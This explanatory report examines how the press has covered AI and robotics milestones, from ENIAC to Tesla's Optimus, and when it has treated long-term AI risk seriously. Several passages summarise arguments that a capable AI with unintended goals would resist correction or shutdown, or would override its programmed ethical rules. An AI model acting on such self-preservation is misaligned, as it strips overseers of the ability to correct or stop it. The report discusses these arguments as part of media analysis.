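# How the press covers robotics and AI breakthroughs, and when it takes long-term risk seriously

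## How a technical result becomes news, and what counts as taking a risk seriously

Most people learn about advances in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics from news reports, and very few read the papers behind them. This coverage consists of stories about what the machines can now do and stories, for a long time much rarer, about whether they could become dangerous on a very large scale. Researchers in journalism and communication study how a laboratory result becomes a headline, whom reporters quote, how much space a subject gets, and why editors left talk of human extinction to science fiction for decades before some of them began to run it as news. Nothing below depends on whether the warnings are correct.

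### From the laboratory to the headline

In July 2025, a team at Johns Hopkins University published a test of a surgical robot called SRT-H in the journal Science Robotics. The Australian science magazine Cosmos gave a good short account of it in *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*. The robot learned from captioned videos of surgeons removing gallbladders from dead pigs. In the test, it performed one part of that operation, the clipping and cutting, on eight pig gallbladders. It succeeded every time, though more slowly than a surgeon. The researchers carefully described the organs as "ex vivo" (outside a living body) and the achievement as "step-level autonomy", but they were also slightly promotional in calling it a milestone toward clinical use.

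Next, a university press office writes a press release with the researchers and often sends it to reporters some days early under embargo, an agreement that nobody publishes before a set hour. Companies may prefer a blog post, a video or a briefing for chosen reporters. Julia Musto's *A robot might perform your next surgery*, in the British outlet The Independent, shows what the Johns Hopkins announcement added, because Musto credits the university with most of her facts. She reports that the robot worked "unflappably" on a "lifelike patient", with 100 percent accuracy and the expertise of a skilled human surgeon. Axel Krieger, a roboticist on the team, spoke of robots that "truly understand surgical procedures".

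The claim grew most at this step, where organs from dead pigs were described as a patient and a success rate as "accuracy". Musto's article also gives the 100 percent figure without saying that it came from eight organs. The omission matters because a robot that fails three times in ten would still complete eight organs in a row about one time in seventeen.

A reporter can restore missing qualifications by reading the paper or calling someone who did not build the machine. Musto quotes Krieger and the lead author, Ji Woong Kim, but nobody outside the team. She reports that the training videos showed pig surgery, but not that the test also used pig organs. She writes that the robot had no human help and, in the next sentence, that it responded to voice commands from the team. She does not explain that SRT-H contains a planning model, which issues instructions in words to a second model that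 moves the instruments. No person stepped in during the eight test runs. An outside roboticist could have cleared this up quickly. The Guardian did get an outside comment, from the Royal College of Surgeons, which appears in a Sri Lankan reprint of its report, The Morning's *Robot surgery on humans could be trialled within decade* (2025).

Editors usually write the headline, which has little room for a qualification like "ex vivo". The Independent's headline promised a robot for "your next surgery", and The Morning left the pigs out of its headline but mentioned them in its first sentence. Other outlets then rewrite the story, often from the release or from each other. New Atlas, a technology site, called it the "world's first surgery" by a robot that learns in real time. ZME Science, drawing on the Guardian, described a "full operation" in its headline but a "full phase" of one in its text,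 although a Johns Hopkins researcher had already told the Guardian that it was "really a full procedure". A writer working from another outlet's rewrite can easily drop another qualification and is unlikely to restore one that is already missing. Outlets can still keep the qualifications, as Cosmos did by putting the pig in its headline and the eight organs and slow pace in its text, although "in pig" is not quite right for organs that had been removed. Coverage of one robot can't show how often each outcome occurs, but it does show where to look.

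### Frames, pegs and storms

The Independent and Cosmos covered the same experiment from different angles, which communication scholars call frames. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more prominent, in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, who is to blame or what to do. His example is American foreign news during the Cold War, which presented certain civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause and US support for the other side as the remedy. When an AI company releases a model that finds flaws in software, a news story could focus on which company is ahead or on who else will soon have such a tool.

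Frames also work by omission. Entman illustrates their power with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people chose between programs against a disease expected to kill 600. 72 percent picked one program when told that 200 people would be saved, but 22 percent picked the identical program when told that 400 would die.

Agenda-setting concerns how much coverage a subject gets. Nguyen and Hekman (2022) explain in *The news framing of artificial intelligence* that the more prominently the news covers an issue, the more it stands out in public discussion. Daily stories about chatbots can lead readers to see AI as important even if every story is about homework.

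Editors need a news peg, a dated event that gives them a reason to run a story today. For the gallbladder robot, the peg was publication in Science Robotics. An argument that future AI may escape human control has no date, so editors tend not to cover it until somebody resigns, signs an open letter or launches a product.

An invested source is a quoted person who builds, sells or seeks funding for the system in the story. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), a study of AI coverage in three US newspapers, applies the term to university researchers who describe their own inventions, a group that would include both of Musto's sources. In the study, 71 percent of the articles that cited only invested sources were mainly positive about AI, compared with 12 percent of those that cited no invested sources.

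Vicsek and colleagues also define hype rhetoric as superlatives and talk of revolution, breakthroughs and disruption that raise expectations of a technology. One article in their sample announced a golden era "where our dreams and science fiction are becoming a reality". They call such rhetoric hype only when attention is also rising.

A media storm is a sudden, large and sustained rise in coverage of one subject across many outlets. Researchers who count storms look for a rise that lasts at least a week, so a robot video that fifty sites cover for only two days would not qualify. The coverage after ChatGPT launched in late 2022 is a plausible AI example.

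### Long-term risk and immediate harms

Long-term risk, which many writers call "existential risk", is the danger that future, more capable AI escapes human control, or causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. One common argument is that developers train AI systems instead of writing out their behavior line by line, so they cannot be sure what goals a system has acquired. A system much more capable than people, with a goal its makers did not intend, would have reason to resist being corrected or switched off, and if it succeeded, people might not get another chance to stop it. In other versions of the argument, a person uses AI to do the damage. "Long-term" describes the kind of harm rather than its date, and some people who warn of it expect the danger within years.

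Immediate harms are those that AI already causes. Nguyen and Hekman list biased data and discrimination, surveillance, disinformation, and cyberwar or cybercrime; lost jobs belong here too. Their examples include software that screens job applications and reproduces sexist biases. For reporters, the difference between immediate harms and long-term risks is largely practical. They can name a rejected applicant, quote the rejection letter and perhaps interview a lawyer, whereas the evidence for a future catastrophe consists of arguments, laboratory tests and forecasts, about which informed people disagree. Neither category is more important by definition, and a single event can belong to both. If an AI system breaks into computers nobody told it to access, it does harm now, and some people will also treat the break-in as evidence about later systems.

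### How researchers measure coverage

A few vivid articles prove little about the press as a whole, so scholars use content analysis. They sample articles, code each one by fixed rules, and count features of the coverage.

What counts as "AI coverage" depends on the sampling rule. Nguyen and Hekman searched four outlets for "AI" and its variants and kept the 3,098 articles that used the term twice in the body, or once in the title or short description. Vicsek and colleagues searched The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022. They kept the 208 articles that a database listed as having AI as a main subject and that dealt with AI in the title or first paragraph. A long profile of a bank that mentions AI twice in passing would meet the first rule but not the second.

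The next step is the coding scheme, the list of questions that coders answer about every article. Vicsek and colleagues used 40 variables, including whether the costs or benefits of AI dominate, who speaks, and whether the article uses hype rhetoric. A study can find only what these questions cover. For example, Nguyen and Hekman detected risks with software whose dictionary was built around their four kinds of immediate harm, so it had no category for human extinction.

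Finally, different people who apply the scheme separately should get the same answers. The usual test is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example with two coders and ten items. Suppose the items are newspaper articles, and a coder writes 1 for an article that mentions long-term risk and 0 for one that does not. Meg writes 1 for two articles, and Owen writes 1 for four. One article gets a 1 from both, and five get a 0 from both.

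Meg and Owen agree on six articles out of ten, which is barely better than chance. Their observed disagreement is 0.4. Together they assigned 20 codes, 14 zeros and 6 ones. Two of these codes drawn at random without replacement would differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 ÷ (20 × 19), or about 0.442, which is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4 ÷ 0.442, or 0.095.

Percent agreement overstates reliability most when coders are looking for something rare, as mentions of long-term risk often are. Suppose two coders read 100 articles and each finds five such mentions, but never in the same article. They agree on 90 percent of the articles, but only because neither found a mention in those, and alpha is slightly below zero. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, reject percent agreement partly because it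 has no meaningful zero point. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) uses thresholds from Krippendorff that treat 0.80 or more as reliable, 0.67 to 0.79 as tentative, and anything lower as unreliable. The three graduate students who coded for Vicsek and colleagues generally exceeded 0.80 after training and practice.

Vague questions produce low agreement scores for both people and AI models. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three people and 13 AI language models code the same political texts from 14 earlier studies. Nearly all the models agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other, and both had trouble with the same texts. When the researchers rewrote one unclear set of instructions, alpha among the people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, still below the level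 needed for tentative conclusions. The coders were untrained, so the human standard was low, and the questions were all yes-or-no. Identifying frames in news coverage is harder. In *Computational frame analysis revisited*, a 2025 comparison of methods for studying news coverage, trained human coding was the most reliable method, and the best model only roughly matched the coders' first round.

A measure can have high agreement and still be a poor one. Two people, or two computers, can count the word "extinction" with an alpha of 1, but the count doesn't show whether the reporter explained the idea or ridiculed it. Entman similarly criticized coders who add up positive and negative statements as if each influenced readers equally.

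### A yardstick for serious treatment

Coverage treats long-term risk as fringe when it omits the risk, ridicules it, or presents it as science fiction or one person's eccentric belief. Counting articles is not enough to distinguish this from serious treatment. The five-part yardstick below was devised for this report and is not an established scale.

1. Placement: whether the outlet runs the story on the front page, in the main bulletin or among its political news, or leaves it to the opinion section and the oddities column.
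2. Range of sources: whether the reporter questions informed people who disagree, including some with nothing to sell. One prophet and one scoffer do not make a range.
3. Mechanism: whether a reader could explain afterward how the harm would come about. "AI could wipe us out" above a picture of a film robot fails this.
4. Testing: whether the reporter checks what people claim, for instance by reading the study or asking what evidence would change their minds. This applies to those who dismiss the danger as much as to those who warn of it.
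5. Duration: whether the outlet comes back with new reporting once the news peg has gone stale.

Placement and duration are fairly easy to count. Judging mechanism and testing requires a reader with clear instructions, and two careful readers will sometimes disagree. The five do not add up to a score, because an outlet can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a front-page story may explain nothing, while a specialist reporter may follow the subject for years on an inside page.

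The list leaves out the volume of coverage because a hundred sites can reprint one alarming quotation without asking any questions. Volume does affect agenda-setting, since people notice what the news repeats. A reporter who sets out the argument for long-term risk and puts it to people who know the field has taken the risk seriously, even if they conclude that the argument is weak.

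## What newspapers printed about earlier milestones, 1946 to 2017

The steps by which eight pig gallbladders became a "lifelike patient" in 2025 were already familiar in 1946, before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. That February, American newspapers introduced readers to ENIAC, a room-sized electronic calculator that University of Pennsylvania engineers had built for the US Army. According to Technical.ly Philly's *ENIAC* (2011), the press release went out on February 14 and the machine became public the next day.

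### ENIAC and the "brain" headlines

Reporters saw a real and impressive demonstration of ENIAC. *ENIAC* (Martin, 1995) quotes Arthur Burks, the mathematician who ran the demonstration. He had the machine add 5,000 numbers, which it finished in one second, before the reporters looked up. It then calculated the path of an artillery shell in 20 seconds, while the shell would have taken 30 seconds to land. People working the same problem by hand needed three days.

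ENIAC's makers promised a lot, but they did not claim it could think. The release, quoted in the Centre for Computing History's *ENIAC is announced*, said the machine was "expected to revolutionize the mathematics of engineering". The Army and the university had reasons to make such claims. Martin reports that prominent scientists at MIT, Harvard and Bell Labs had regarded ENIAC as a waste of public money, and the team wanted funds for its successor. But the War Department warned that ENIAC did not replace creative human thinking, and John Mauchly, one of its two inventors, "took pains" to tell the Baltimore Sun the same thing.

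The Associated Press called ENIAC a "30-ton monster" in the story that *ENIAC 75* (2021) transcribes. Time called it the "latest and greatest mechanical brain", and Philadelphia's Evening Bulletin said it "Thinks Faster than Einstein". Of the 26 newspaper headlines dated February 15 that Martin prints, ten contain the word "brain", though one only calls ENIAC somebody's "brain child". None contains "giant brain", the phrase people now attach to this coverage, which Edmund Berkeley made famous with a book in 1949. The New York Times, the Washington Post and the Boston Daily Globe all referred to a computer or calculator.

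A story with a sober headline could still overstate what ENIAC could do. The Pittsburgh Press's *Supercalculator gives answers in minutes to problems scientists work on for months* (1946) avoided the word "brain" in its headline but credited ENIAC with the ability to make "long-range weather predictions". Meteorologists first ran forecasts on it in 1950, and a 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute. Conversely, the New York Journal-American put "Robot Brain" in its headline but included the War Department's caution in the text. Martin adds that ENIAC's first job, in late 1945, was a calculation for the design of the hydrogen bomb, a fact the demonstration left out.

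Corrections did little to stop the press from calling computers brains. In November 1946 the London Times headlined a piece on ENIAC "An Electronic Brain", and the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had used the machine, wrote in to object. The paper printed his letter and conceded in its headline that the term was misleading. British and American papers kept using it, and heise online's *World Computer Day* reports that Der Spiegel described ENIAC as a machine brain in 1950.

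Martin first argued in a 1993 paper, *The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine*, that such headlines shaped public attitudes for decades by raising hopes and then producing disappointment and distrust. As evidence, she sorted the headlines of 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles by the nouns, adjectives and verbs they applied to the machine. She also cites surveys from 1963, 1971, 1981 and 1991, in which a significant number of people still agreed that computers can think like humans, or that "electronic brain machines" are strange and frightening.

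The survey answers resemble the headlines, but that doesn't show that the headlines caused them. Nobody had asked the public about thinking machines before February 1946, and films and pulp magazines had been full of robots for years. The clippings came from the papers of a patent lawsuit, so they are not a random sample, and Martin reports no check on whether a second coder would have sorted them the same way. Her study is good evidence of what newspapers printed, but its claim that the headlines influenced readers is plausible and unproven.

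### The Navy's perceptron

In July 1958 the US Navy invited reporters to see the perceptron, a design for a machine that would learn to recognize patterns. Its inventor was Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. Nobody had built one yet, so a large IBM computer simulated it. An operator fed in cards with squares marked on the left or the right, and after about fifty tries the program could tell the two kinds apart.

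The next day the New York Times printed a wire story under the headline "New Navy Device Learns by Doing". According to its first sentence, the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

In the preface to *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1961) listed press coverage as one of three reasons other scientists had turned against his program. He compared reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and quoted an Oklahoma headline about a "Frankenstein Monster". But he thought the coverage mattered less than the scientists' failure to see that he was modeling the brain rather than inventing gadgets.

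He had a point about Oklahoma, but most of the exaggeration started with him. In an article that summer, Rosenblatt (1958) announced that there would soon be a machine that could recognize its surroundings "without any human training or control". The Times attributed almost exactly the same words to the Navy. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* also traces the line about conscious, self-reproducing brains to Rosenblatt.

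Rosenblatt's full article described a much more modest machine. He predicted that a small perceptron, after training on 100 squares and 100 circles, would classify a new square or circle correctly 85 percent of the time. Without an experimenter to correct it, the first version he developed eventually gave the same answer to every input, which is hard to reconcile with the phrase "without any human training".

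Retellings have added their own errors. Five days after the first story, the Times ran another under the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* takes this second story to describe the Mark I, a machine with 400 light sensors that Rosenblatt's colleagues had not yet finished.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published a book proving that the simplest perceptrons could not learn certain basic distinctions, and interest in the approach shrank for years. But today's leading AI systems are enormous neural networks related to the perceptron. The predictions in the 1958 reports now look less foolish than their claims about what the Navy could demonstrate at the time.

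### Shakey, the "first electronic person"

The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed Shakey, a wheeled rack of electronics with a television camera on top, between 1966 and 1972 with Pentagon money. Its builders wrote in their 1964 proposal that the work would "ultimately lead to" machines for tasks thought to require human intelligence, according to Nilsson (2010), who was one of them. Their achievement was important but fairly narrow. Shakey could look at a scene, plan a series of moves, carry them out and revise the plan when something went wrong. It did this in half a dozen rooms of large blocks, which the team had painted so that the camera could find the edges.

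In November 1970, Life magazine ran a long feature on the robot Shakey, *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970; the spelling is his). Darrach described the robot pushing a ramp up to a platform, rolling up it and knocking off a block. He attributed the title phrase to a young scientist at SRI. He also wrote that Shakey had an "ego" and was "thinking" the same thought as he was, and he thought that with the right equipment it could roam the moon for months.

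Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), a group that includes two of the robot's builders, recall in *Shakey* that the journalist, Darrach, "seemed to hyperventilate a bit". Darrach described Shakey rolling down a corridor at about four miles an hour, a speed at which it would cover a kilometer in about nine minutes. According to Kuipers and colleagues, the robot worked slowly and laboriously and probably never covered a kilometer in its whole career. SRI's *Shakey the Robot* cites the article's "electronic person" label as a sign of public interest.

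In the most famous passage, Darrach quotes Minsky as predicting that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Within months of that, the machine would reach genius level. Minsky maintained that Darrach had misquoted him. The historians Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier both record this denial, but people who repeat the forecast often leave it out.

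It is hard to say who was right. Darrach was careless enough to call Alan Turing "Ronald", but Minsky did make bold forecasts. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* quotes two from 1967. In one, he said people would substantially solve the problem of creating AI "within a generation", a much longer timeline than three to eight years. In the other, he said that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets", and Life printed a milder version of this joke. The disputed quotation matters less because Darrach checked it with other researchers, many of whom found it somewhat wishful and asked for 15 years instead. Both deadlines passed, and by 1982 Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

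Much of the article concerns long-term risk, though this part is less well remembered. Darrach explains that governments and companies would hand more and more decisions to computers because it was efficient. Programmers might add ethical rules, but a computer that could write its own programs could also write one that overrode them, without any malice. Such a computer might then design a better one, and so on. When Darrach asks Minsky why people couldn't just unplug it, Minsky answers that switching off a system that runs a country's economy or defense would be like cutting off the country's food supply.

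By the criteria above, the article does well on placement and mechanism but fails on testing. Darrach mentions that many computer scientists considered talk of autonomous computers "hoopla", but he dismisses most of them as hardware engineers and doesn't name or quote any of them. He also doesn't ask how anyone would get from a robot that needed painted blocks to a machine that could run the Pentagon. A reader who remembered the article in 1978 could reasonably have dismissed the danger along with the timetable.

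### Chess and Go

IBM and Google later arranged events that were much easier to report because games have scores. In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in New York. It searched about 200 million positions a second on chips that IBM's engineers had designed only for chess. Before the match, Newsweek put Kasparov on its cover under the words "The Brain's Last Stand". IBM was more modest, and its website answered "no" to the question of whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence. Kasparov hinted that a human had helped the machine and asked for a rematch, but IBM declined and retired Deep Blue.

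Two months later, the New York Times quoted an astrophysicist, Piet Hut, who thought it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat the best humans at the board game Go. Nineteen years later, in March 2016, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul. AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, had learned from human games and from playing against itself. Collections of bad AI predictions often include Minsky's and rarely include Hut's, but newspapers have printed forecasts that put AI milestones too late as well as too early.

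Some of the AlphaGo coverage was very good. Cade Metz of Wired reported from the match and explained why one move in the second game, which commentators at first took for a mistake, had astonished professionals. He also gave proper attention to Lee's single win. Within days the South Korean government promised about $860 million for AI research, which suggests that people there took the result seriously. Still, in both contests a source with a stake in the result had chosen the opponent, the date and the task, and so had provided both the news and the occasion for reporting it.

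### A factory death, a robot citizen and a secret language

In the summer of 2015, a robot at a Volkswagen plant in Baunatal, Germany, seized a young contractor who was helping to install it and crushed him against a metal plate. A company spokesman said the first findings pointed to human error, a conclusion that clearly suited Volkswagen. Time's headline was "Robot Kills Man at Volkswagen Plant", and others were similar. Sarah O'Connor, a Financial Times journalist, posted the news on Twitter, where thousands of people noticed that her name was almost the same as that of Sarah Connor, the heroine of the *Terminator* films.

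Time's headline was accurate, but it helped make an immediate, preventable harm into a story about machines turning on people. The machine was an ordinary industrial arm with no intentions, and the more useful question was why it could move while a person stood within its reach. Such accidents were not new, either. A year earlier, the New York Times had reported that US safety data showed at least 33 workplace deaths and injuries from robots over three decades.

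Sophia, a talking robot with a rubbery human face, was made by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. In October 2017, at an investment conference in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia announced that it had made the robot a citizen. News outlets around the world repeated the announcement, often without asking what the citizenship consisted of or who had written the robot's lines. When the moderator raised fears of a bad future with AI, Sophia told him he had been "reading too much Elon Musk". Musk had been warning about AI since 2014, and the company got a laugh from his warnings while promoting its robot.

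A few weeks later Ben Goertzel, Hanson's chief scientist, acknowledged to The Verge that Sophia was nowhere near human-level intelligence, though he defended the impression it made. In January 2018 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, compared Sophia to a conjuring trick and called an outlet that had published an "interview" with it complicit in a scam.

LeCun's laboratory had just had a similar experience. In June 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook published *Deal or No Deal?*, about chatbots that bargained over books, hats and balls. When two bots trained against each other, both drifted into repetitive, broken English because the scoring did not reward proper writing. The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they kept one of the two fixed during training and reported this in the paper.

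Fast Company interviewed the Facebook team in July and asked in its headline whether anyone should stop AI from inventing languages that humans can't understand. By the end of the month, The Independent reported that Facebook had "shut down" its robots after they began talking in their own language. Facebook had made a routine adjustment to the experiment, and an account of it had been public for six weeks. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage irresponsible and pointed out that changing an experiment's settings is not the same as unplugging an AI.

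### What happened to the warnings

Over the same decades, several well-qualified people argued that machines might escape human control, and the press gave them some attention. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, was famous enough that the New York Times asked him in 1949 for an essay on the coming machine age, but the paper published none of it until 2013, when it printed extracts. In a 1960 article in Science, Wiener argued that a learning machine could act too fast for people to correct it, so they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it was the one they really wanted. Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that learned to play checkers, published a rebuttal in the same journal. This exchange treated the risk seriously, with a mechanism and an informed opponent, but its readers were scientists. U.S. News & World Report did interview Wiener for a general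 audience in 1964, under the headline "Machines Smarter than Men?"

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, wrote the classic statement of runaway machine improvement in 1965. He argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, and would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good remarked that hardly anyone made this point outside science fiction. His paper appeared in a technical series, with no news event to give reporters a reason to cover it. Five years later Darrach made the same argument in Life and credited it to researchers at MIT.

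Bill Joy had much more success with the press. He was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems when Wired published his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in April 2000. Joy feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would give individuals the means of mass destruction and might eventually produce machines that displaced humanity, and he proposed that researchers abandon some lines of work. The Washington Post covered the essay as news. In Germany, the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung printed a translation and covered the debate in its culture pages. Expert critics answered him, including John Seely Brown of Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. Joy's standing helped, because he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology, but his argument produced few new events to report, and news coverage faded.

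In February 2009 the main professional society for AI researchers convened a panel at Asilomar, in California, to consider the field's long-term future. John Markoff reported on it in the New York Times that July, under the headline *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*. The panel's members were mostly skeptical about an "intelligence explosion" and about a large-scale loss of control. The article mentioned their doubts about superintelligence and spent much of its space on nearer concerns, such as criminals' use of AI and lost jobs. The headline was more sensational than either the article or the panel's views, much as had happened with ENIAC.

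### The thinking machine as a myth

In *Imagining the thinking machine*, Natale and Ballatore (2020) offer an explanation for why such stories kept appearing. They analyzed AI articles in Scientific American and New Scientist from the 1950s to the early 1970s and described the growth of a technological myth, the idea of a machine that perfectly reproduces the human mind. A myth in this sense is a story that organizes how people think about a technology, whether or not the story is true.

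Natale and Ballatore found three patterns. Writers borrowed concepts from other fields to describe what computers did, as Darrach did with Shakey's "ego". They also wrote as if present limitations would soon disappear. Life, for example, said a "slightly more advanced" Shakey with legs would soon climb stairs. The third pattern was constant controversy over whether the claims for AI were true, which Natale and Ballatore count as part of the myth. In a later chapter, they argue that even failures have kept the myth going, because each one restarts the debate about whether a thinking machine is possible.

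This helps to explain why Hartree's letter achieved so little, since a published denial that machines think still raises the question of whether they do. It may also explain why warnings and hype appeared together so easily, since both assume that very powerful machines are on the way. But if success, failure and argument all sustain the myth, it is hard to imagine coverage that would count against the theory. Its evidence also comes from two magazines for technically minded readers, which are a poor guide to what people read in the Tulsa papers.

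### Why these cases survived

Historians and columnists return to these episodes because they make good stories, and they have little reason to revisit dull, accurate reports. Almost no one quotes the New York Times's accurate headline for ENIAC, "Electronic Computer Flashes Answers, May Speed Engineering". Wiener and Good are well known now for their warnings largely because later writers on AI risk claimed them as predecessors, while other predictions of doom from the 1960s, perhaps much sillier ones, have been forgotten. As with the gallbladder robot, cases picked this way cannot show how often qualifications get lost, or whether reporters omitted more of them in 2017 than in 1946.

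## Company announcements and robot demonstrations compared with the coverage they received

To learn how often reporters drop qualifications or add claims, researchers have to start with the announcements, including the dull ones. They collect the press releases that a group of institutions issued over a fixed period, find the stories that followed each one, and compare the main claims. A reporter may have copied a claim, strengthened it, qualified it, or checked it against other evidence. Researchers also need a record of the actual result, because a reporter who copies an exaggerated release still misleads readers.

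### The precedent from health research

The best measurements come from medicine. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, and 668 related news stories, with the original journal articles. They counted any claim stronger than the article's as exaggeration. They looked for more direct advice, causal claims drawn from correlations, and claims about humans drawn from work on animals, cells or simulations. They graded causal claims on a seven-point scale, so a release that changed "associated with" to "might increase" had exaggerated, and a newspaper that wrote "increases" had exaggerated more.

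Between 33 and 40 percent of the releases contained exaggeration, depending on the type of claim. News stories usually contained it too when the release did, and seldom otherwise. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with releases from 2014 and 2015. The table gives the percentage of news stories with exaggeration in each case.

| Type of exaggeration | 2011, release exaggerated | 2011, release did not | 2014–15, release exaggerated | 2014–15, release did not |
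|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58 | 17 | 49 | 60 |
| Cause from correlation | 81 | 18 | 82 | 16 |
| Humans from animals, cells or simulations | 86 | 10 | 72 | 9 |

The result for advice disappeared in the second study. Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggeration was the cause. Under that definition, a reporter exaggerates if they cover a study on the benefits of chocolate and sensibly tell readers not to eat too much. The other two results held up well.

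Exaggeration did not clearly increase coverage. In the 2011 sample, 57 percent of releases with inflated causal claims got some coverage, compared with 50 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Releases with a caveat about cause were covered at least as often as those without one, though few had any. However, Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

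Neither British study proves that the releases caused the exaggeration. Some findings may tempt both press officers and reporters to overstate them, and nobody tested the effect of a release by sending out two versions of it. But reporters do work from releases, and the gaps are very large, so it's reasonable to think that the universities were responsible for much of the exaggeration.

### Whether the pattern carries over to AI

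The gallbladder robot fits the pattern, since describing organs from dead pigs as a "lifelike patient" is an inference from animals to humans. Press offices make similar mistakes with computing research. *Disseminating Research News in HCI* (2020), a study of publicity for research on human-computer interaction, describes a university release that wrongly named the US Department of Defense as a project's funder, even though the researchers had told the press officer otherwise. The university retracted the error, but it stayed in the international news for days. Even in astrobiology, where some speculation is hard to avoid, *Communicating astrobiology and the search for life elsewhere* found far less of it in scientific papers than in press releases and news articles.

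Unlike universities, AI companies may publish no paper at all, or only a technical report written by their own staff and not reviewed by a journal. If the report is inflated, a news story that repeats its claims will still count as accurate when compared with it. But reporters can try a chatbot themselves, which they can't do with a cancer drug, and rival companies readily point out weak claims. It is hard to say which effect is larger. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* points out that AI reporting depends heavily on company news. Articles that quote only sources with a stake in the technology tend to be favorable.

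Nobody appears to have repeated the health studies with AI companies' announcements. The closest work from 2026, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), describes a collection of 128,131 press releases on all subjects, with a record of whether any of 17 outlets covered each one. The coverage a company's other releases had received predicted whether a release was covered better than its topic did. So a famous AI company can probably get into the news without exaggerating, but the data only show whether outlets ran a story, not whether the story was accurate. The only evidence on accuracy comes from individual cases, most of them well known because somebody complained.

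### Tesla's bartenders

On October 10, 2024, Tesla presented its humanoid robot, Optimus, to investors, analysts and fans at the Warner Bros. studio lot near Los Angeles. The robots danced, poured drinks and played rock, paper, scissors with guests. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told the crowd that Optimus could babysit, walk the dog and mow the lawn. "Whatever you can think of, it will do," he said. Tesla employees were helping to operate the robots at the event, but Musk did not tell the crowd this.

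Guests quickly found out that people were helping to operate the robots. Entrepreneur's *‘Not Yet Fully Autonomous’* reproduces an October 11 post by someone who asked the robot at the bar whether it was remotely controlled and was told that it was "assisted by a human". The electric-car site Electrek reported that an employee with a signaling device was near each robot. On October 12 the video reviewer Marques Brownlee wrote that he had seen either the greatest robotics demonstration in history or one that people were mostly controlling remotely.

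Bloomberg reported on October 14 that Tesla's Optimus robots had relied partly on remote operators at the Cybercab event. BNN Bloomberg carried the report that day as *Tesla Optimus Bots Were Remotely Operated at Cybercab Event* (2024), and the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024) gives more detail. According to people familiar with the event, the robots used AI to walk on their own, while employees elsewhere oversaw many of their interactions with guests. Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks earlier, which left too little time to prepare the software. Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's questions.

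On October 11, the trade site Robotics 24/7 published Culverhouse (2024), *Tesla says ‘future is autonomous’ at We, Robot event*. A caption says that Optimus "interacted with guests and poured drinks", which is accurate but doesn't mention the human help. *Optimus bots take the stage in Tesla’s ‘We, Robot’ event* (2024), published by the Philippine site Inquirer.net on October 15, a day after Bloomberg's report, opens by saying that the robots "wowed the crowd". It doesn't mention possible human help until the third paragraph, and attributes the claim only to some attendees. The Ukrainian site Mezha.Media (2024) instead understated AI's role, writing that the robots themselves had all but admitted that AI had nothing to do with the show, when in fact AI controlled their walking.

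Financial analysts were just as divided. Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley told CNBC he thought the robots had relied on people and did not show "significant progress", according to Xataka On. Gene Munster, who runs an investment firm, conceded that Tesla had "fooled" him but still liked what he saw. When an Optimus fell over at a demonstration in December 2025, Fortune (2025) recalled the remote-controlled bartenders and also quoted Musk's more recent assurance that a video of the robot doing martial arts was "AI, not tele-operated".

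### A housekeeper with an operator

A year after the Tesla event, the robot maker 1X did disclose the human help, in one vague sentence. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) announced in *NEO Home Robot* on October 28 that customers could order a humanoid for $20,000 and expect it in 2026. They wrote that NEO "automates everyday chores" such as folding laundry and tidying, and that an owner could schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it through chores it could not yet do. They did not explain that this expert would be an employee in a virtual-reality headset, looking into the owner's home through the robot's cameras. They also did not say how many chores NEO could do on its own.

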